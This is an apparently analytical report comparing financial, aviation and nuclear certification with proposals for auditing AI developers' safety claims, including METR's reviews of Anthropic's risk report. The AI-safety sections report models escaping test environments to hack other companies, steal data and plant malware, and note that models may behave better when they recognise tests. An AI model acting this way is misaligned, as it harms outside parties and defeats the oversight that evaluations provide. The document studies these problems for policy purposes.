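Suppose the model proposes 10,000 journal entries in March. A reviewer picks 60 at random, checks each against the original documents and finds no error. If the model gets a share *p* of its entries wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is very nearly

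(1 − *p*)^60

The reviewer wants the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 4.9% of the entries are wrong, but that could still be 490 of the 10,000. (Dividing three by the sample size gives almost the same percentage.) To lower the limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 300 entries without finding an error, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 2,600.

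This limit also counts entries rather than dollars. Suppose 9,800 of the entries are routine and 200 are unusual, and the model gets every routine entry right but half of the unusual ones wrong. Then only 1% of all entries are wrong, well within the limit. But if each of those 100 mistakes overstates profit by $300,000, Ardley's accounts are wrong by $30 million, well above its $20 million threshold for a material error. A random sample of 60 would include about one unusual entry on average, and more than half the time it would contain no mistakes.

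| What goes wrong | Wrong entries among the 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 reveals no error |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs on 5% of entries of every kind | 500 | 5% |
| The model errs on half of the 200 unusual entries | 100 | 55% |
| The same, and the reviewer notices only half of the errors sampled | 100 | 74% |
| The model fails to propose 100 entries that it should have | 0 | 100% |

If the reviewer took 30 entries only from the unusual group, the chance of missing the problem in the second row would be less than one in a billion. But someone would have to know which entries are unusual. Ardley could separate large amounts and new suppliers. It could also follow one of COSO's examples, in which the software posts an entry automatically only if the model's confidence score passes a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a person.

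None of this would catch the missing expense in COSO's billing case, because there was no entry to sample. To find it, the reviewer would have to start from the list of suppliers and look for costs that the model had not recorded.

The third row of the table concerns the reviewer, who is also part of the control. Under AS 2201, an auditor must test a control directly and can't conclude that it works just because the accounts contain no errors. Ardley could add some deliberately wrong entries to the batch and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half, finding no errors in a sample of 60 limits the error rate only to about 9.7%.

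The same arithmetic applies to entries that clerks prepare, and clerks may well make more mistakes than the model. But accountants have long experience of where clerks go wrong, and a clerk puzzled by a contract may ask someone about it. Accountants will find it harder to predict which entries will confuse a new model. This difficulty matters even more for an AI-executed order, because an order important enough to need a senior official's approval is likely to resemble the 200 unusual entries. A good record on routine work would therefore be weak evidence that the order is sound.

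Sampling is even less useful for estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, because the reviewer has no correct answer to compare them with. O'Bannon (2026) writes in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI now produces some of the estimates that outside auditors review. Ardley can compare last year's estimates with what customers later paid, but only long after its officers have signed.

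### What regulators and practitioners expect of the officer

On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the responsible use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and he has said the SEC plans to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, 2026).

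Hohl says managers remain responsible for the accounts and the controls and can't pass that responsibility to a technology vendor, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). Companies should have people review more of a system's work while its reliability is unproven. Later they may gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but they may not give up human oversight.

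This means an officer may sign for entries that nobody has read, provided the company has good grounds for trusting the system that produced them. The same was already true of Ardley's warehouse deliveries. It is less clear how much testing would count as good grounds. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that Michal Dusza, Hohl's deputy, had said in June that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance and that companies should expect reminders and questions. SEC staff statements also have no legal force, as Hohl noted in an earlier statement, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*.

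Dusza asked whether managers know which of their vendors' systems use AI, and some do not. In March Hohl said that companies had told him they weren't really using AI, but that when he probed he found it in expense claims and reconciliations, according to KPMG's *Q&A with Kurt Hohl, SEC chief accountant*. Others may be using tools that contain AI without realising it. An officer in that position will find it hard to defend clause 4 of the Section 302 certificate, which requires an evaluation of the controls. Clause 6 could cause trouble too, because a vendor's update might significantly change the controls without the officers hearing about it.

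COSO's guidance is more specific about evidence. COSO considers a company to be relying on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. Suppose Ardley's model matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the model's matches. Ardley is then relying on the model, and should record the instructions, settings, model version, reasons for its sampling and how it dealt with exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching on a sample and documents the review, COSO does not count this as reliance and accepts that less evidence may be enough.

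That distinction seems to overstate what sampling can verify. A manager who repeats the match for 60 of 10,000 entries still relies on the model for the other 9,940.

COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine a "control failure" by setting acceptable error levels instead of using a simple pass or fail. This would suit the certificate fairly well, since the officers have only ever vouched for reasonable assurance. But Ardley would have to set the level before seeing the results, and in dollars as well as the number of entries.

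Auditors have had less help from their own regulator. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said audit firms needed clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has since issued a practice aid advising auditors to find out early in an audit how far a company relies on AI, and to consider how AI differs from ordinary automation (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026).

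*When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) is more pessimistic. Sampath, a finance consultant, argues that officers who signed used to rely on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment. A model can't testify or defend a number to an auditor, so the chain now has a gap. Sampath describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every rule but didn't check the payment data, which was wrong. As a result, the client overpaid some vendors and underpaid others.

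This example is about the older kind of automation, and the mistake is close to the one at Allfirst. The argument about explanations is stronger, but it makes the old arrangement look better than it was. HealthSouth's accountants could all have explained their entries, and for years they gave the auditors false explanations. Investigators can also rerun a saved model on the same invoice with one detail changed to see whether the entry changes, which they can't do with a clerk. Sampath's practical advice that the finance department should set the thresholds and be responsible for the tests is sounder, because if finance leaves them to the IT department and IT leaves them to the vendor, the officer has nobody to ask.

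### No known test case

Hohl and Dusza did not mention an enforcement case or a restatement over an AI-produced figure in their March and June remarks, and COSO and Sampath don't either. The missing expense in COSO's example led only to an adjustment the following month. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's head of enforcement has named at least two kinds of AI-related fraud that the agency is looking for, but neither concerns accounts that AI helped to prepare. One is using AI to deceive people on social media, and the other is failing to properly disclose a company's use of AI.

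There may be cases that nobody has connected with AI, since a company that corrects its accounts doesn't always explain whether a person or a program made the mistake. Cases can also take years to reach a court. Basin Water corrected its 2006 accounts in February 2009, and the SEC sued its officers two years later. On the same timetable, a serious error in accounts for 2025 would come to light in 2028 and reach a court in 2030. The SEC may move faster now, because in August 2026 it announced a new enforcement unit for accounting and financial reporting, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Until a court hears a case involving AI, the nearest legal guide is the Ninth Circuit's requirement of "a sufficient basis to believe", which the judges wrote with human bookkeepers in mind.

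## Proposals to make aircraft makers and AI developers certify safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania Law School proposed requiring the chief executives of aircraft makers to certify safety, as securities law already requires them to certify accounts.

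### Who signed for the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. A Boeing engineer in this role might examine the test results for a flight-control system and sign a finding that the system meets a particular FAA rule. The FAA relies on many such findings when it approves the design.

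At Boeing, only lower-level engineers and managers took part in certifying the MAX, according to Blazer and Coglianese's essay. It was as if Ardley's 30 unit heads had signed their sub-certifications but the chief executive had signed nothing.

These employees could face criminal charges for false reports to the government, but Blazer and Coglianese doubted that prosecuting them would change incentives at the top of the company. Later events gave this view some support. The Justice Department charged only one person over the MAX, a technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of the crashes, faced charges under securities law instead. That September he agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

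### Could a chief executive sign for an aircraft?

Blazer and Coglianese gave three answers to the objection that chief executives lack the expertise and time to review the hundreds of technical tests behind a new aircraft. First, chief executives cannot check every bookkeeping entry either, yet they still certify the accounts. Second, Boeing's chief executive had two degrees in aerospace subjects, so he presumably knew more about aircraft safety than about accounting. Third, even an executive without technical knowledge chooses the people who do the safety work, oversees the internal controls and shapes the company's culture.

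The point about degrees is the weakest. An aerospace engineer can't review hundreds of tests personally, and Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had studied accounting.

The objection is too broad, because it would also stop anyone from certifying a large company's accounts. But executives can sign for accounts because other people have tested the controls and given them evidence. An aircraft maker would need similar evidence, and in some ways it has better evidence than a retailer does. The FAA requires that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can test components against that target.

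The MAX also shows how such evidence can fail. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS activation and counter it within seconds. Under that assumption, the failure was not catastrophic and the design could rely on one sensor. Every engineer who accepted the assumption could honestly sign the findings that followed from it, so more signatures gave no more protection, as with the faulty stock software that Ardley's units shared.

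A chief executive's signature would have helped only if it had led someone to test the assumption. It might have done so, because an executive who could go to prison has a reason to ask which single mistake could bring down the aircraft, and to send somebody outside the programme to look for it. But the penalty that Blazer and Coglianese wanted to adopt applies to people who knowingly sign something false, so an executive who sincerely believed the analysis would not have faced it.

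The essay also relies on optimistic evidence about Sarbanes-Oxley. It cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors said certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting, and concludes that the requirement had prevented fraud as intended. But the survey measured the opinions of auditors, whose profession gained work from the Act. Rice and Weber found that only about a third of companies with misstatements caused by weak controls had reported the weakness in time, which is harder to reconcile with the essay's conclusion.

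### What Congress did instead

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. It did not require a chief executive to certify that an aircraft was safe.

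The FAA later required a weaker form of executive signature. In 2024 it extended to aircraft manufacturers a rule that already applied to airlines. Each company must name an "accountable executive" who has final authority over its operations and controls its money and staff. This person must sign the company's safety policy, which sets out aims and duties. The signer accepts responsibility for the company's safety system, as in the opening of clause 4 of the Section 302 certificate, but does not certify having evaluated the system and found that it works.

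### Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

AI developers publish their own findings about whether their models are dangerous. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, compares this with corporate accounting before 2002, when companies also knew much more than outsiders, had reasons to make themselves look good and faced too little outside scrutiny. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also bar companies from avoiding blame by treating an AI system as a legal person.

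*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a more detailed plan. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. Government examiners would check the company's practices under a system modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The officer would resemble the FAA's accountable executive more than a chief executive signing the accounts.

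An incident from 2026 shows why the wording of any AI certificate would matter. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months earlier. Anthropic's models had used the connection to break into three other companies, stealing data from one and planting malware in another.

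Nobody detected these break-ins when they happened, so an Anthropic executive could have truthfully certified that spring that they knew of no such incident, but the statement would have been useless. Certifying that the company had evaluated its controls for detecting break-ins would have required somebody to test whether those controls could detect one.

### A bill under which the outsider signs

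The FRONTIER Act, the most developed proposal in Congress, would require the signature somewhere else. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to report on whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and the lead auditor would sign the results. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate. Its lead partner would certify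 that the report was accurate and complete, and that the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and had followed the rules.

No officer of the developer signs in either check. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company's officers sign first, and the auditor then gives a separate opinion. Under the bill, the people who know the most about the model would make no personal statement, although the company would have to describe how it was responding to the verifier's recommendations. A developer that breaks these rules would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. Thirty days of violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, or 0.6% of the minimum three-year revenue for a company in the top group.

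The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless an injured person, or the family of someone killed, can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few organisations would take the job, because one mistake could cost them billions. But investors can sue a financial auditor for much less than wilful misconduct. The main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its licence, which the bill requires if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

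The bill would also require a harder judgment from verifiers than accounting standards require from auditors, who don't have to decide whether a company's products are worth the harm they might do. Precautions are acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands.

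The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and this exclusion matters most for an official approving an AI-executed order. A verifier could therefore report that a model was acceptable without considering its use in a lawful military operation. Weapons also go through a separate approval process.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

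States are trying similar ideas. Illinois's legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed this year.

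AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes these state measures and objects that, as under the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. A strict certifier could therefore lose business to a lenient one. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

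Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment by itself can't be a decisive objection. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. Neither rule stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. ARI's proposal handles this problem better. It would begin with only government examiners, because ARI sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. If a market develops, two verifiers would eventually examine each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. A lenient verifier would then have to explain why it missed problems that the other had found.

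Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose at most $2 billion, whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion, so it has little reason to care about the difference. Freedman and Hadfield add that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk to base prices on. If they are right, insurers would need verifiers too. Freedman has an interest in this, since he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for verifiers.

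### The law as it stands

No US law in force appears to require a named officer to sign an AI developer's safety statement. According to ARI, three states have enacted laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It holds the company responsible and does not require anyone to certify the framework.

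The European Union's AI Act comes closer to executive certification, though for different products. The maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must draw up a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The person who signs it must give their name and function, but need not be a senior executive. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay.

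Ordinary securities law may apply to AI executives first. The chief executives of Alphabet and Meta already sign Section 302 certificates, and clause 2 covers everything in the report, including any statements about AI safety that would matter to investors. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. A company's top officers and most of its directors must sign such a filing. Investors can sue the signers over a material falsehood in it, but the signers have a defense if they can show they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. This standard is fairly demanding, but it protects investors, and a model could endanger the public in ways the filing doesn't cover.

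### The White House accord

In September 2026, several AI companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Officials met with six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3 to set deadlines.

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to have its own safety team and an outside auditor for its models in place by December 31, 2026. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for introducing internal controls, partly to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have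 an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the announced terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the order of events differs. The companies are setting the minimum standards themselves and will hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor who starts work in January may therefore have nothing yet to measure the controls against. The announced terms also don't require an officer to sign a certificate.

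| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who signs | What the signature vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 302 | In force | Chief executive and finance chief | Their own knowledge, and the process behind the report |
| FAA safety policy | In force | Accountable executive | The company's safety aims and duties |
| EU declaration for high-risk AI | Enacted, with a delay proposed | A person acting for the maker | That the system meets the Act's requirements |
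| FRONTIER Act assessment | Bill in committee | The verifier's lead partner | The report's accuracy, and the verifier's competence and independence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody, in the announced terms | Nothing |

### The nearest thing to an auditor's opinion

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already begun doing something like an audit, with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) as its subject. In one part of the report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. It breaks this argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

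Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name. The commentary also reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively gave that risk a worse rating. In accounting terms, the gap was a material weakness and the new rating was something like a restatement.

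METR published its review in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

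Financial auditors can similarly conclude that a company's accounts are accurate but its internal controls have a material weakness. However, accounts cover a year that has ended, while a safety report has to remain accurate for models still in use and is a guide to the next ones.

It matters a great deal which reason supports the conclusion. A rough way to write the risk is

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the model is capable of catastrophe

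Suppose the first chance is known only to lie between 1% and 30%, and the second between 10% and 50%. If the third is 0.1%, the risk is at most 0.015%, and the uncertainty about the other two hardly matters. If a later model raises the third to 50%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 7.5%. These numbers are invented, and the three chances probably aren't independent, since a more capable model may also be better at defeating safeguards. But the example shows how a correct low rating can become wrong when the next model is released.

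### What the evaluators could see and publish

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented, but kept their conclusions.

Anthropic then began letting outsiders see information it can't publish and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that publishing some of the relevant information would help malicious people or competitors. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six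 évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

The first results of deeper access came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

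Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to describe which important evidence was missing.

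| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Made no redactions | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

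A company's auditor doesn't publish its working papers either, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out the arrangement. But investors can accept an auditor's short opinion because they know roughly what work the standards required, whereas METR's readers have to rely much more on METR's judgment.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the AI evaluator METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

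The complaint about METR's authority is stronger than the one about its independence. A listed company can replace its auditor but must have one, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR and still sell its models. METR's record counts in favour of its independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that a risk was very low, and both of METR's autumn reviews included findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Reviewers on friendly terms with a company can still be candid, but accountants have independence rules because nobody can rely on that candour.

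### What accounting has and AI safety lacks

An auditor who examines Ardley's stock knows what the stock figure is supposed to measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety hasn't reached this stage. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A model may do well on a behavioural test because it was trained to do well on such tests. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its own report, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better under test could make a sample misleading, much as HealthSouth's accountants did by keeping false entries below the size that auditors examined.

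Cotra concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more on producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can judge it. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the November redactions, and it suggests that hiring auditors by December 31 may be premature. Still, auditors could check simpler claims in the meantime, such as whether a company monitored every model it said it did.

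Accounting also has a long record of failures. Rice and colleagues could study 659 restatements from about six years and work out which warnings had come in time. AI developers have a few disclosed incidents and no catastrophe to learn from, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If developers had released 20 comparable models without one, the sampling formula used for Ardley's journal entries would show only that the chance of a catastrophe per release was probably below about 14%. The next model would also be more capable than those 20, so even that limit might not apply to it.

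In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this by stating how much an audit can establish. They define four levels of assurance. Current practice at its best reaches the first, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Financial auditors have had decades of practice with a simpler subject, and HealthSouth's still did not rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want the conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail.

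Aviation has precise standards, a long accident record and a regulator that supervises the engineers who sign on its behalf. Boeing still relied on a faulty assumption in designing the 737 MAX, so these institutions do not guarantee safety. But they let investigators identify the assumption, and they gave the FAA the power to ground the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed the software.

No regulator inspects AI safety auditors the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, call for a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give part of that job to the Commerce Department. Unless Congress acts first, the auditors that the six companies hire this month will answer mainly to those companies.

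## The nuclear stockpile and Army compliance reports

Every year four US officials report in writing on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and would work, although the United States has not exploded one since 1992. Three of them direct the national laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and the fourth commands Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for using strategic nuclear forces. Army officers sign many routine statements, such as that every soldier in a unit has taken a required course. Officers themselves say many of these are false, even though most would be far easier to check than a warhead.

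### Has testing resumed?

President Clinton ordered the first yearly assessments in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he also set the condition that a president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the energy and defence secretaries advised that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States kept its moratorium on testing.

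The moratorium now looks less secure. In autumn 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department tests them in many ways. Some people thought the president meant test flights of missiles.

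Trump's threat followed US accusations that China and Russia had carried out very small nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed these accusations, and monitoring data on the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 are inconclusive.

The United States does not appear to have tested a nuclear weapon as of early December 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, set off a large underground blast in Nevada on September 30, which NNSA (2026) described as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests. The administration's 2027 budget request had no line for testing nuclear weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The four officials therefore still have to judge the weapons without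 nuclear tests.

### From the laboratories to the president

The assessment requirement was long in section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Congress moved it to title 10 in 2025, and the current section is titled *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Each of the four officials must assess every type of weapon for which he or she is directly responsible. GAO found that one cycle takes about 14 months, so each annual cycle begins before the last has ended.

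Each laboratory director must appoint at least one "red team" to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. It must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The red team gives its findings to the director, who can disagree with them but must summarise and discuss them in the report.

The NNSA may also set up a "dual validation team". Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, and the team's members come from whichever one did not lead the work on the warhead. They have access to all the data from past tests and do their own calculations and experiments. Strategic Command has separate advisers, mostly retired weapons designers and military officers.

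The four officials send their reports to the energy or defence secretary by December 1. The two secretaries must pass them to the president by February 1 "without change", though they may add comments and their own conclusions. The president forwards everything to Congress by March 15. If the president misses that deadline, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by March 30. A president who dislikes a report can therefore delay it by about two weeks but can't lawfully keep it from Congress.

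The law also requires each official to state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, which test and why nothing else would resolve it. Officials must list tests that would be useful but aren't necessary, and identify anything that made it harder to judge the weapons accurately. By contrast, a chief executive signs a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate on the basis of his or her knowledge, but doesn't have to describe what was impossible to find out.

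The laboratories call this process an assessment because they use "certification" for something narrower. A director certifies a new warhead once, when it meets its military requirements, and it stays certified until somebody withdraws the certification or retires the weapon. The yearly report says whether the warhead still meets the same standards, so it is a certification in the same broader sense as the executive's certificate.

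Officials told GAO that if a weapon needed a nuclear test, the president and Congress would hear about it immediately instead of in the yearly report.

### Confidence without a full test

Engineers can fully test a warhead's electronics but not its nuclear part, which works in two stages. The first stage, the primary, has to release enough energy to make the second work properly. The laboratories rely on computer models, records of past nuclear tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction to judge whether it would. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, the laboratory bases its yearly letter on data from its own archive.

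In 2001 the laboratories began organising this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review that Congress had requested, explains it with a "cliff chart". Performance stays steady while the primary's output is above a threshold and drops sharply below it. The margin, *M*, is the distance between the lowest output that engineers expect and the threshold. The uncertainty, *U*, is the total possible error in the estimates of those two values.

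Suppose a primary must produce at least 100 units of energy, give or take 8, and engineers expect it to produce at least 130, give or take 12. (The warhead and all its numbers are invented.) Then

*M* = 130 − 100 = 30

*U* = 8 + 12 = 20

*M*/*U* = 30/20 = 1.5

In the worst case the engineers consider credible, the primary produces 118 units and needs to produce only 108, so the weapon still works. If *M*/*U* were below 1, the lowest credible output would be less than the highest credible requirement.

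The ratio is also useful for tracking a weapon as it ages. Suppose the expected output falls by one unit a year and the uncertainty grows by half a unit a year. After five years *M* is 25 and *U* is 22.5, so the ratio has fallen to 1.1. It reaches 1 after about six years and eight months, so the laboratory would have to replace the ageing part before then.

A ratio barely above 1 is not very reassuring, because *U* is an estimate and could be too low. The National Academies' example of a healthy ratio is a detonator that needs 100 volts and receives 150, with a total uncertainty of 15 volts, which gives a ratio of 3.3.

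Los Alamos applied the method to the W88, a submarine missile warhead whose primary had a small margin from the start because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight. The analysis led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase the margin, according to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*. Los Alamos was also able to close an investigation that had been open for nine years.

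### What the ratio can hide

The National Academies called the method "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But they found serious weaknesses. For example, the laboratories had not agreed whether *U* should represent one standard deviation or two.

In the invented example, suppose both estimates follow a bell curve and their errors are independent. If the 8 and the 12 are each one standard deviation, the primary has about a 1 in 50 chance of falling short. If they are each two standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. A president who read only that *M*/*U* was 1.5 could not tell which case applied.

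A single confidence figure can also describe two different dangers. The National Academies imagine a device with a 90% chance of working. In one case, loose manufacturing means that 10% of the devices are duds, so using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the other case, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that scientists have misjudged some property of the material and every device will fail, so using a second one doesn't help. Ardley's faulty stock software created this second danger, because all 30 unit heads would be wrong together. An AI system that plans hundreds of strikes could also create it, if each plan contains the same mistake.

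The models also represent some of the physics only crudely and omit some of it, possibly including effects that nobody has recognised. Scientists adjust four settings, which the National Academies call "knobs", until the models match old test results. The knobs represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of how a nuclear weapon explodes. A model adjusted this way may match every past test and still be wrong about a warhead whose parts have aged or changed.

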